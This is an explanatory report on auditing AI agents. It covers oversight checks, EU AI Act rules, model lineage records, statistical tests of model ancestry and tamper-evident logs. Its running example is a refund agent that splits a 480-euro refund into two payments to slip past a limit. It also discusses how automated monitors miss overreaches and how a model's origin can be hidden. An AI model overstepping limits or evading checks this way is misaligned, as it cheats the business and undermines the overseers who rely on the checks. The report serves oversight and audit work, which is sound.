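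The sorting will sometimes be wrong. Anthropic's automated check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses the company examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent. A refund agent's checker could make the same mistake by treating approval of one payment as permission for the next.

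Another option is to have people review plans. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, but only 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections may be about taste rather than safety, but the difference suggests that people read plans more closely. A reviewer would also immediately see the split in a plan to "refund 480 euros in two payments of 240". The gateway would still have to check that the agent kept to the plan.

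The shop can also review a random sample of refunds afterwards. It should sample whole orders, so that split payments appear together. If employees check 5% of orders, they have a 5% chance of finding any one split refund. If the agent splits refunds on 50 orders, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Sampling is good at finding repeated mistakes, but it can't prevent a single costly one.

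The most sensible arrangement is for the shop to write rules that block the bad actions it can define, reserve human approval for large or irreversible actions, and review a sample of the rest. The shop should also plant harmless test requests among the real ones, as Anthropic did in its experiment, because otherwise it can't know whether its reviewers would catch a bad refund.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

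Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. Article 12 covers the duty to keep logs.

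Article 14 does not yet apply. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already subject to EU safety law. An agent that only handles refunds would probably not count as high-risk.

Under Article 26(5), organisations that use a high-risk system must suspend it if they have reason to think it presents certain risks. Perez objects that the Act doesn't specify who may order a suspension, what evidence they need or when the system may start again. A stop button also may not stop sub-agents running on another company's servers.

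Article 14 sets no minimum for how often reviewers must catch a bad request. A company could provide every control the law requires and still employ reviewers who, like Anthropic's testers, miss six out of seven dangerous commands. The word "effectively" gives a regulator grounds to object, but the regulator would need approval records and test results to prove that the oversight was ineffective.

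## Recording where a model came from

The shop deployed a new version of its model the day before the split refund. An auditor can tell from the logs that this version handled the request, but not how it differs from the previous one. To find that out, the auditor needs the model's lineage, which is the chain of base models, training runs, data and edits that led to the model in use. A shop might take a base model from another organisation, fine-tune it (train it further) on its own refund conversations, and deploy it with a system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every request. A change at any of these steps could affect how the agent handles a 480-euro refund.

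### Lineage as a graph

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has a general standard for such histories, called PROV, which represents them as graphs. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines three types of node:

- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a dataset, a model version or a payment.
- An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. A training run is an activity.
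- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent. It can be a person, an organisation or a program, so the term is much broader than "AI agent".

The links between nodes have names in the past tense, because they record what happened. In PROV's notation, a graph for the refund case might look like this:

```
// the decision
wasGeneratedBy(second-payment, run-7c1e, 2026-05-12T10:02:17)
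used(run-7c1e, deployment-58, 2026-05-12T10:02:11)
wasAssociatedWith(run-7c1e, refund-agent)
actedOnBehalfOf(refund-agent, shop)

// the deployment
wasGeneratedBy(deployment-58, release-58, 2026-05-11T16:40:00)
used(release-58, system-prompt-12)
used(release-58, model-v7)
wasAssociatedWith(release-58, operations-team)
wasDerivedFrom(deployment-58, deployment-57, [prov:type='prov:Revision'])

// the model
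wasGeneratedBy(model-v7, fine-tuning-31, 2026-05-08T19:15:00)
used(fine-tuning-31, base-model-b)
used(fine-tuning-31, refund-chats-3)
used(fine-tuning-31, returns-policy-2)
wasDerivedFrom(model-v7, base-model-b)
wasAttributedTo(base-model-b, model-maker)
```

Deployment 58 is a separate entity from deployment 57, even though customers use the same chat window for both. W3C's example is a car, which can be one entity in Boston and another after someone drives it to Cambridge. If the shop used a single "deployment" node and overwrote it with each release, the graph would lose the history that the auditor needs.

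To find out what changed, the auditor can start from the payment and work backwards. In SPARQL, a standard language for querying graphs, the query could be:

```
SELECT ?deployment ?live ?model WHERE {
  :second-payment  prov:wasGeneratedBy   ?run .
  ?run             prov:used             ?current .
  ?current         prov:wasRevisionOf*   ?deployment .
  ?deployment      prov:generatedAtTime  ?live ;
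                   prov:wasGeneratedBy   ?release .
  ?release         prov:used             ?model .
  ?model           a                     :ModelVersion .
}
ORDER BY DESC(?live) LIMIT 2
```

The asterisk tells the software to include the current deployment and all its predecessors. The last line keeps the two most recent:

| Deployment | Went live | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 58 | 11 May, 16:40 | v7 |
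| 57 | 3 March, 09:10 | v6 |

The model therefore changed the day before the refund. If the same query for system prompts returns version 12 both times, the prompt did not change. The auditor can then compare the two fine-tuning runs and might find that the newer dataset includes conversations in which employees split large refunds.

That would be a promising lead, but the graph can't prove that those conversations caused the split. W3C warns that even derivation can't be inferred just because a process used one entity and produced another, since a painter may mix paint that never reaches the canvas. Similarly, a training run can load a dataset and then filter out every example. Someone has to state the derivation explicitly, and PROV doesn't specify how they should establish it.

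Several parties usually write parts of the graph. PROV lets them group their statements into a bundle, which is an entity with an author and a date. The shop can attribute the statements about the base model to the model's maker and the rest to its own staff. The auditor still has to decide how far to believe each party.

### The records behind the graph

Several kinds of record can provide evidence for each part of the graph. An attestation is a signed statement about an artefact that anyone with the public key can check. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of a model's components and dependencies, usually in the SPDX 3.0 or CycloneDX format. A model card is a document that describes a model for its users.

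| Record | Who writes it | What a check can prove | What rests on the writer's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content hash | Anyone who has the file | Two files are identical | What the file is and where it came from |
| Signed model files | Usually the publisher | The holder of a particular key signed exactly these files | How the publisher trained the model |
| Build attestation | The system that ran the training, or its operator | The holder of a key stated that these inputs produced this output | Whether the statement is true and complete |
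| AI bill of materials | The publisher, or a tool that reads the publisher's documentation | The file has the required fields in the right form | Nearly all of its content |
| Model card and base-model field | Whoever uploads the model | Little beyond the existence of the claim | The claim itself |

Signing a model has become fairly easy. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format from the Open Source Security Foundation for signing all of a model's files at once. The signing program computes a hash of each file, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. To verify the model, a user checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest. If anyone has altered a listed file, its hash won't match.

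A valid signature means little unless the user knows whose key made it. The format accepts company certificates, self-signed certificates and plain keys, as well as Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to a login. With Sigstore, the user checks the signature against a named identity and the company that vouches for that login, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*. An attacker can sign with a throwaway account, so the signature may not identify the attacker, although Google (2023) wrote that a tampered model would either fail verification or lead directly back to the attacker.

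A valid signature alone also doesn't record a model's lineage. When the format came out, its developers were still working on adding training data sources, the model version and the hardware used. An early release of the signing software already used the in-toto attestation format, which pairs a list of files with claims about them. *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* explains that the developers planned to add model-card information to the claims later.

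SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for describing how software was built. For a fine-tuned model, a build attestation could list the hashes of the base model, datasets, training code and resulting model. The attestation is much better evidence if a separate training platform writes and signs it, because the developer then can't simply invent the inputs. Some research tools go further and use trusted execution environments, processors that sign a statement of which program ran on which data. The auditor then has to trust the processor's maker rather than the developer's account of what ran.

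### A signed model and the file people run

A signature on the original model may not cover the file that the shop runs. Many people who run models on their own machines use a quantised copy, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory. A third party often makes this copy and can sign it, but the signature would still be valid if that party had deliberately inserted a hidden fault.

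An outsider could check the copy by repeating the conversion and comparing the hashes. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of quantised models on Hugging Face. None of the 198 that contained a model file recorded enough information to rebuild it exactly. By comparison, independent tests can reproduce over 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux.

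The count was zero partly because the researchers' definition of success required a record of the build environment, such as the compiler and its settings, and the file format has no field for it. The original weights and calibration data were available for up to 148 of the 198 repositories. In a trial with eight files, the researchers could rebuild only one from the information on the model cards. After adding two missing details, a compiler setting and the precision used for each part of the model, they rebuilt seven of the eight exactly on one common type of processor.

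The gap therefore looks easy to close. One compiler setting made the tested conversions match across two types of machine, and the model's prediction error rose by only 0.06%, which was within the noise. The refund graph would show the conversion, with those settings, as another activity between model v7 and the deployment. Repeating the conversion would not reveal a fault already present in the original weights, since an accurate conversion would copy the fault.

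### What uploaders disclose

Most lineage information about public models comes from the people who upload them. On Hugging Face, an uploader can name the parent model in a base-model field and list datasets and a licence. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used these fields to build family trees from 1.86 million models. One IBM model had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. About 67% of the models had a model card.

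Three sets of figures show how often uploaders provide the details. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, collected metadata for 1.9 million models. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, generated bills of materials for models with more than 100 downloads. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier study of 159,000 models.

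| Source of the figures | Models | Name a base model | Name datasets | State a licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jewitt and colleagues | 1,922,385 | 29.6% | 7.1% | Not given |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 | Not given | 39.35% | 73.14% |
| Earlier study cited in *When Models Meet Users* | 159,000 | Not given | 14% | 32% |

The differences probably come more from the samples than from any trend, because people who publish popular models tend to document them better. The base-model figure is also hard to interpret. A model trained from scratch has no parent to name, so some of the remaining 70% may be complete as they are, but readers can't tell them from undeclared copies when the field is empty for both.

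The bills of materials scored an average of 54.31 out of 100 for completeness, and none scored above 68.7. Even these scores may overstate the quality of the documentation, because nearly every file had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 files (0.22%) had one that was more than placeholder text. The field for intended use was empty in every file, but this may understate what uploaders documented, since it looks more like a failure of the software that generated the files than an omission by all of them. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the software's extraction method may affect which fields appear.

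Licences matter to an auditor because they determine whether the shop may use the model. Jewitt and colleagues examined 4,077 models labelled with one of three permissive licences, which let people reuse a work if they keep its licence text and copyright notice. Only 4.2% of the models included the full text, and 3.2% included both the text and a notice. Among models and datasets from large organisations, 7 of 462 (1.5%) had both. By comparison, 74.2% of applications on the code-sharing site GitHub had both.

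A missing licence text leaves a model's terms uncertain, even if its label is correct, and makes the terms of later models uncertain too. Of 58 links from a properly documented dataset to a model trained on it, only 16 preserved the dataset's notice. Laufer and colleagues also found that licences tend to become more permissive from parent to child, sometimes contrary to the parent's terms. An uploader generally can't grant rights that the parent's owner withheld, so the shop should check the licence of every ancestor.

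There is much less evidence on whether the fields are accurate. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) took 2,055 cases with a known base model and searched the text of each model card for model names. The correct name appeared in 54.3% of cases, and was nearly always the first one mentioned. The accepted answers probably came from the uploaders' own base-model fields. If so, the result measures how often the text of a card matches its field, not whether the field is correct.

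Some entries for a model's parent are unusable. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes filtering out entries that gave only a generic name or a folder on someone's own computer, and entries that listed a model as its own parent. The last error can happen innocently, when someone fine-tunes a model again and uploads it under the same name. A plausible but false parent is a more serious problem. No check of the entry's format will catch it, though statistical tests of ancestry sometimes can.

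### Joining lineage to the agent's actions

Model cards and signatures describe a model before anyone uses it, while the traces in the shop's log begin when a customer sends a message. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) aims to connect the two by extending PROV with types for AI agents, tool executions, model calls, prompts, responses and models.

Programmers add a marker to each tool's code so that the software records the tool's inputs and outputs. A wrapper around the language model records each prompt and response, along with the model's name, provider and settings. The software links each tool execution to the model call that informed it. Because all these records are in one graph, a single query can trace a payment, for example, back through the prompt and response to the model.

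The researchers' example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. After each layer, a physics simulation scores the options for the next one, and an agent that uses GPT-4o chooses among them. Each choice affects the next, so one mistake can spread through the whole part. The researchers describe five queries, including retrieving the prompt behind a surprising choice and tracing faulty data back to its origin and forward to everything it affected.

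This only demonstrates what the graph can represent, and the researchers call the evaluation preliminary. The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development, and they report no tests of how complete the records were. The software stores only an identifier and a name for the agent, although the design allows for version details. In the paper's example, the tool calls the model, whereas the refund agent's model calls the tool, so the shop might have to add the link between them itself.

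A model's history should attach to its model node in PROV-AGENT. That history can come from the lifecycle record that Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*. Their software records an event whenever someone registers a dataset, starts a fine-tuning run, evaluates a model, deploys it or changes its configuration. Each event has a time, an actor and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. A hash chain links the events to make later changes to the record detectable.

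Human decisions go into the same record. An approval event names who authorised a release and for what purpose, a waiver records a permitted exception to the usual controls, and an attestation event contains a statement about something like data licensing. For the refund agent, part of the record might look like this:

| Time | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May, 19:15 | Fine-tuning finished | Model v7, dataset refund-chats-3 |
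| 9 May, 11:02 | Evaluation | 200 test refunds, none above 300 euros |
| 11 May, 15:30 | Approval | Head of customer service, all refunds |
| 11 May, 16:40 | Deployment completed | Deployment 58, model v7 |

To find the version in use at 10:02 on 12 May, the auditor takes the last deployment completed before that time and checks for later changes or rollbacks. In this invented example, the auditor can also see from the record that the shop tested the model only on small refunds before approving it for all refunds, which neither a signature nor a model card would show.

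Ojewale and colleagues also address the problem that no single company has the whole history. A model maker that won't share its logs can publish a signed pointer with the location of a log entry and a few fields that are safe to share, such as a version identifier and a file hash. The shop can then link its record to the maker's without seeing the entry's contents. In a dispute, an auditor with permission can open the entry and check that it matches the pointer.

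The proposal comes with working open-source code, but the paper doesn't report a trial with real auditors. Users enter the name of the person responsible when they run the command to record an approval, so the command needs the same login check as the refund approvals. The researchers accept that the trail shows the order of events but not their causes.

### When the user never sees the weights

If the shop rents its model from a provider, it only sends and receives text, so it has no files to hash and no signature to verify. Its lineage graph can record the model's name but not what the model was built from.

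A model name that ends in "latest" usually points to whichever version the provider currently recommends, while one that contains a date is supposed to stay fixed. OpenTelemetry's conventions include a field for the model that answered, which can help with "latest" names by recording the specific version behind them, though that information also comes from the provider.

A silent update is a change that the provider makes without changing the model's name. The provider could replace the weights, switch to a quantised copy to save money, or alter a filter or hidden instruction. The earlier query would then return the same model for both days, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that nothing had changed.

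The shop can look for such changes by running the same test refunds every day. Because a model's output varies, it has to compare rates rather than single answers. If the old version splits 2% of test refunds and the new one splits 20%, 50 daily tests would produce about one split a day before the update and ten a day after it. That jump would be strong evidence of a change, though it wouldn't show what the provider had done. The tests would also miss any change that affected only other kinds of request.

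Providers could offer better evidence by signing each output. Sharif proposes a framework for this in an Internet-Draft, which is a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force and not an adopted standard. Sharif points out that model signing doesn't cover a model's outputs, and states that no production system signs each output in a way that ties it to a specific model version and its training data. The provider could sign each response together with separate hashes of the weights and the surrounding configuration, and the shop would store this with the tool call. A new hash on 11 May would reveal the update without disclosing the weights, and the provider couldn't easily deny it later.

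Such a signature would prove only what the provider had stated, and a dishonest provider could run a cheaper model and sign the hash of the better one. A trusted execution environment could make this much harder by having the processor attest to the files it loaded. The hash would still only identify the weights, so the shop would learn nothing about the training data unless the provider also attested to it.

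For the refund case, the provider's most useful commitment might simply be to keep each old version available for a few months after replacing it. Once the provider retires the old version, nobody outside the company can run both versions through the same refund tests in a framework such as Inspect.

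## Testing a claim about a model's ancestry

Suppose the shop bought its refund model from a supplier that claims, in a signed model card, to have trained it from scratch. Other shops then report that agents built on a public base model tend to split large payments. The shop wants to know whether its own model descends from that base model, but so far its only evidence is the supplier's claim.

Researchers have developed statistical tests for this situation. Each test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that the two models are unrelated in some precise sense. It then produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if that assumption were true. A very small p-value is evidence against the assumption.

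| What the test compares | Null hypothesis | Needed from the candidate parent | Needed from the suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | The suspect agrees with the candidate no more often than with an unrelated model | Answers to prompts | Answers to prompts |
| Weights | The two sets of weights are independent, as when training began from separate random numbers | Weights | Weights |
| Traces of training order | The suspect is independent of the random order of the candidate's training data | Training data, in order | The probabilities it gives to pieces of text, or enough answers to estimate them |

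### Comparing outputs

A fine-tuned model often continues a sentence with the same word as its parent. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, turn this into a test:

1. The tester draws random, unfinished sentences as prompts. Phrases such as "To be or not to" are useless, because nearly every model continues them in the same way.
2. The suspect, the candidate parent and several unrelated control models each supply the next token, which is a word or part of a word.
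3. The tester calculates μ, the share of prompts on which the suspect and the candidate parent agree, and μᵢ, the same share for the suspect and control model i.
4. For each control, a z-test compares the two shares. The null hypothesis is μ ≤ μᵢ.
5. The tester declares a match only after rejecting the null hypothesis for every control.

Running many comparisons raises the chance of a false alarm, so the thresholds are stricter than usual. With ten controls, the smallest p-value has to be at most 0.05/10, the next at most 0.05/9, and so on.

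The researchers tried this on two collections of popular models from Hugging Face. In the table, precision is the share of declared matches that were correct, and recall is the share of true parents that the test found.

| Prompts | Precision, models of 1 to 4 billion parameters | Recall | Precision, models below 1 billion | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
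| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Using more prompts identifies more parents but also produces more false matches. With a large enough sample, the test detects small similarities that have other causes, so a tiny p-value may not indicate ancestry. In these trials, the test picked the parent from a list. When the tester named one suspected parent in advance, precision was close to 100%.

A retest by Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, was much less favourable. They ran the method on 770 pairs of models, and a related pair scored higher than an unrelated one 55.6% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The main problem seems to have been that many of the suspect models received their prompts in a chat template, while the base models received plain text. When every model received plain text, the figure rose to 98.8%.

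Their own method uses multiple-choice questions, which make the wording of an answer matter less. From 3,000 questions, it selects 40 that the parent consistently and confidently gets wrong and that an unrelated model tends to answer differently. The method's name comes from the study of manuscripts, in which scholars infer which text was copied from which from the variants they share. In one example, a fine-tuned version of a Qwen model kept 39 of its parent's 40 answers, while an unrelated Qwen model gave only 10 of them.

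Across the 770 pairs, Stemma found 87.8% of the related ones at a threshold where it wrongly linked 1% of the unrelated ones. That error rate is fine for checking one suspected parent, but if the shop compared its model with 1,000 unrelated candidates, it should expect about ten false matches. Zhang and colleagues say that nobody should use a score as the sole basis for an accusation.

### A worked example

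Suppose that the shop uses 1,000 prompts. Unrelated models agree with the candidate parent on 40% of them, and the suspect agrees with it on 47%. (To keep the arithmetic short, this measures every model against the parent, whereas the published test measures agreement with the suspect.) The one-sided z-score is

z = (0.47 − 0.40) / √(0.40 × 0.60 / 1,000) ≈ 4.5

which corresponds to a p-value of about 3 in a million. The number looks decisive, but it needs several assumptions.

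It treats the 40% as exact. If that rate was also measured on 1,000 prompts with a single control model, it has its own sampling error. The usual formula for comparing two measured rates then gives a z-score of about 3.2 and a p-value of about 0.0008. That formula assumes the two models answered separate sets of prompts. If they answered the same ones, it is better to compare their answers prompt by prompt.

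The prompts also have to be independent. If the 1,000 prompts were ten near-identical versions of each of 100 sentences, and all ten versions always gave the same result, the shop would effectively have only 100 observations. The z-score would fall to 1.4, which is weak evidence.

The most doubtful assumption is that all unrelated models agree with the parent at the same rate. The formula accounts for chance in the choice of prompts but not for differences between models. If unrelated models' rates averaged 40% with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, a model at 47% would be less than two standard deviations above average. The shop would need more control models, because more prompts would only make the 47% estimate more precise.

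Even if every assumption holds, a low p-value shows only that the suspect agrees with the candidate more than chance would explain, not how likely it is that the supplier told the truth.

### Comparing weights

If the supplier hands over the weights, the shop can use a much stronger test. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) relies on the order of a model's hidden units. A layer contains thousands of these units, and each starts with random weights. Swapping two units along with their connections doesn't change the model's output, so their order is arbitrary. If two models were trained from separate random starts, there is no particular reason for unit 17 in one to resemble unit 17 in the other. Fine-tuning changes the units' weights but keeps the units in the same order.

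The test works through the model layer by layer:

1. It calculates how similar each unit in one model is to each unit in the other.
2. It pairs the units so that the total similarity is as high as possible. Let π(i) be the partner of unit i.
3. It measures how closely the pairing follows the original order, using Spearman's rank correlation. For h units, this is r = 1 − 6 Σ (π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1)).
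4. It converts r into a p-value and combines the p-values from all layers.

If every unit pairs with its counterpart, r is 1. For independent models, the pairing is effectively a random shuffle and r is close to 0. The p-value is exact whatever data the developers used, as long as the training method treats all units alike, which standard methods do.

The researchers applied the test to all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture. It identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. The researchers also trained two models on the same data from different random starts, and ran four versions of the test at four stages of training. One of the 16 p-values was below 0.05, about what chance would produce.

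Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this test by shuffling the units after fine-tuning. A second version, designed to resist shuffling, pairs the two models' units twice, using two sets of internal activations that any shuffle has to rearrange in the same way, and checks whether the pairings agree. It gives no exact p-value, but its results on the 141 unrelated model pairs were spread as evenly as real p-values would be. It also works on models of different sizes, and showed which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had reused in the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

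A positive result doesn't show whether one model is the other's parent or both descend from a third. Release dates sometimes help. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) tries to recover which model descends from which by combining several signals from the weights into one fingerprint. It argues that existing approaches often fail to tell lineages apart.

### Traces of training order

The third approach doesn't need the suspect's weights, but it requires a lot from the candidate parent's developer. Language models tend to retain text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. Developers usually shuffle their training data, so a model trained independently cannot reflect the order they used. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) look for traces of the candidate parent's training order in the suspect in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. A palimpsest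 is a parchment on which older writing remains faintly visible under the new.

The tester takes a random sample of passages xᵢ from the parent's training data and notes the time tᵢ at which each appeared. The statistic is

φ = ρ( log[ P(xᵢ) / P₀(xᵢ) ], tᵢ )

where P is the probability that the suspect gives to a passage, P₀ is the probability from an unrelated reference model, and ρ is again Spearman's correlation. Dividing by P₀ corrects for the fact that some passages are easy for any model to predict. If the suspect is independent of the training run, φ should be close to zero.

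For true descendants, the correlation φ was typically only 0.001 to 0.1, so the test needs many passages. A φ of 0.01 gives a p-value of about 0.0008 with 100,000 passages and about 10⁻²³ with a million.

The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of models with public training data. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. The test also revealed that one model, pythia-2.8b-deduped, is almost certainly mislabeled. According to its documentation, it was trained on a version of the data with duplicates removed, but its p-value was 0.91 for the order of that dataset and about 10⁻⁶⁰ for the order of the version with duplicates.

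If a service returns only text, the tester can estimate the probabilities from repeated answers. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that a typical test costs about $179 at May 2025 prices for one of OpenAI's cheaper models. The larger obstacle is that most developers keep their training data secret. A developer can run the test itself, but outsiders then have to trust the result. The researchers suggest that a developer could release the order of just part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

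### What weakens the tests

Heavy retraining can erase evidence of a model's ancestry. The weight test held up well, and still identified a mathematics model after further training equal to 37.5% of its parent's original run. Outputs drift more easily. When Zhu and colleagues compared output distributions, CodeLlama was further from its parent, Llama 2, than two independently trained models were. The training-order test also missed some true descendants, including fin-pythia-1.4b (p = 0.64). The three clearest misses had become much worse at predicting their parent's training text, so evading the test through retraining may considerably reduce a model's quality.

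Shared training data can make unrelated models appear related. Kuditipudi and colleagues showed this with two Pythia models trained separately on nearly the same text. The two matched on 79.8% of next tokens, while one of them matched its own fine-tuned version on only 77.1%. The output comparison of Nikolić and colleagues would have linked the two separate models with a p-value of about 0.00001. The training-order test correctly found no link, because the developers had shuffled the data differently for each run. Output comparison alone can therefore mislead when two models come from the same developer.

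**Distillation** means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. Under the weight test, a distilled model counts as independent if it started from its own random weights. That is correct by the test's definition, but it doesn't help a company whose model someone has copied this way. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, found that the student alone reveals little about its teacher. They therefore measure how much more probable each candidate teacher's answers are under the student than under an earlier version of it. In controlled trials with 19 students and four candidate teachers, this method identified the right teacher every time. Without the earlier version, the same likelihood measure identified the right teacher for two of the seven students of a Llama model and for none of the other students.

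The trials covered only student models that learned from a single teacher's answers in the last stage of training. Commercial models may have several teachers, and those teachers may have learned from each other. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, instead train some models on the teacher's reasoning and others without it, then check which group the suspect model resembles. Their test detected every distilled model at a significance level of 0.02, but the study was small and preliminary, and it used only one teacher.

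**Merged models** combine the weights of several parents, but the output test identifies at most one. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) extend the comparison to several ancestors in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*. They test the hypothesis that all candidates are equally close to the suspect. If the test rejects it, they move the closest candidate to a list of likely ancestors and repeat the test on the rest. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the final list included both in 96% of cases and averaged 2.1 models.

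This improves on testing each candidate separately, which produced more false matches as the pool grew. But unrelated models are rarely exactly equally close, so a rejection shows that one candidate is unusually similar, not that it is an ancestor. Qiu and colleagues also propose using a high p-value as evidence that a model is not derived from any candidate. This is risky because using too few prompts could also produce a high p-value. *modelDNA* (2026) instead works from the weights of merged models, using sampled fingerprints to separate their components.

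**Poor controls** mainly affect the output test. If the suspect model writes code and the controls are general chat models, any other coding model will look like its parent. If a control descends from the same parent without the tester knowing, the test may miss a real link. Nikolić and colleagues found that with four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% on the larger models and below 10% on the smaller, more varied ones.

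In the worked example, the shop should therefore include models that are good at customer service, and at least one that the candidate parent's developer trained in a separate run. It should also send every model the same plain prompts. A supplier that knows the questions in advance could alter the answers, and neither Nikolić and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested their methods against that.

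### Disputes over undisclosed base models

In March 2026, Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, released a model called Composer 2. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), users noticed references to Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and pressed Cursor for an explanation. Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. The Decoder named the base model in a 21 March update to its launch report, *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026).

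The answer mattered partly because Kimi's licence requires very large commercial products to display the model's name. Lee Robinson of Cursor said that only about a quarter of the computing power used for the final model went into the base, and the rest went into Cursor's own training. Cursor later described the process in a paper. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* summarises the process as training Kimi's open weights further on a large dataset of code, then using reinforcement learning in a simulated version of Cursor's agent software.

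A leftover name and the company's admission settled the matter, and neither report mentions a statistical test. Outsiders would have had trouble running one. Cursor hadn't published the weights, so they couldn't use the weight test. They could query the model through Cursor's product, but the product's standing instructions might have interfered with a comparison of outputs, much as the chat templates did in the 2026 retest. By Robinson's figures, Cursor's retraining also used about three times as much computing power as the base model's training, which is probably far more retraining than most of the models in these studies had received.

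The tests suited an earlier case better because Zhu and colleagues could directly compare the leaked weights of Miqu-70B, a model from the French company Mistral, with those of Meta's Llama 2-70B. The p-value was again too small to represent, while two other models of the same size gave p-values of 0.57 and 0.54. The test can't show which model came first, but Llama 2 was already public when Miqu leaked.

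Rawat and colleagues compared possible teachers for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and found that DeepSeek-R1 was the best match. They present this as evidence of possible distillation. Without training records or an admission like Cursor's, it's hard to see how an outsider could confirm that distillation occurred.

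## Making records reveal alteration

The shop keeps the records that would show whether its agent broke the refund limit, and it may have reasons to change them. In an ordinary log file, an employee could delete the second 240-euro payment without leaving a trace. A tamper-evident log lets other people detect the deletion later, though it can't prevent it.

### Chaining the entries together

The kind of hash that identifies a model's files can also help reveal changes to a log. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte hash. Changing one character of the input gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

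A separate hash for each entry would not help much, because whoever deletes an entry can delete its hash too. In a hash chain, each hash therefore also covers the one before it:

h_i = H(e_i || h_{i−1})

Here e_i is entry number i, H is the hash function, and || means that the software joins the two pieces of data. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed value such as a row of zeros. With invented and much shortened hashes, the refund log might look like this:

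| i | Entry | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer requests 480 euros for order A-1093 | 0000 | 91c4 |
| 2 | Payment of 240 euros, 10:02:14 | 91c4 | 5e0b |
| 3 | Payment of 240 euros, 10:02:16 | 5e0b | c72d |
| 4 | Agent tells the customer that the refund is complete | c72d | 08fa |

Suppose an employee deletes entry 3. An auditor checking the log then computes the hash of entry 4 using 5e0b, the hash of entry 2. The result doesn't match the recorded hash, 08fa, so the check fails. If the employee deleted entry 4 instead, the check would still pass, because no later entry depends on it.

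The employee can also replace 08fa with the newly computed hash. The log then has three entries, passes every check and shows a single payment of 240 euros. This requires no secret, so anyone who can write to the whole log can do it, however many later entries they have to recompute.

A digital signature on the latest hash would stop an employee who doesn't have the private key, but the shop itself could sign the rebuilt log. Someone outside the shop needs a copy of an earlier hash to expose that.

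### Proving one entry among a million

A chain is slow to check, because an auditor who wants to confirm one old payment has to work through every later entry. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. For the four refund entries, let L₁ to L₄ be the hashes of the individual entries:

N₁₂ = H(L₁ || L₂)
N₃₄ = H(L₃ || L₄)
root = H(N₁₂ || N₃₄)

To prove that the second payment is in the log, the shop gives the auditor the entry along with L₄ and N₁₂. The auditor computes L₃ from the entry, combines it with L₄ to get N₃₄, and combines that with N₁₂. The auditor then compares the result with a root obtained earlier. This is called an inclusion proof. The auditor doesn't need to see the other entries, which may concern other customers.

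Each additional hash in the proof doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a proof for a log with a million entries needs about 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, 20 hashes take up 640 bytes, and the proof also includes a note of which side each hash belongs on.

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) built a log on such a tree and tested it with 80 million events. A proof that a randomly chosen event was in the log took up 3 KB, while a classic hash chain might have required 800 MB.

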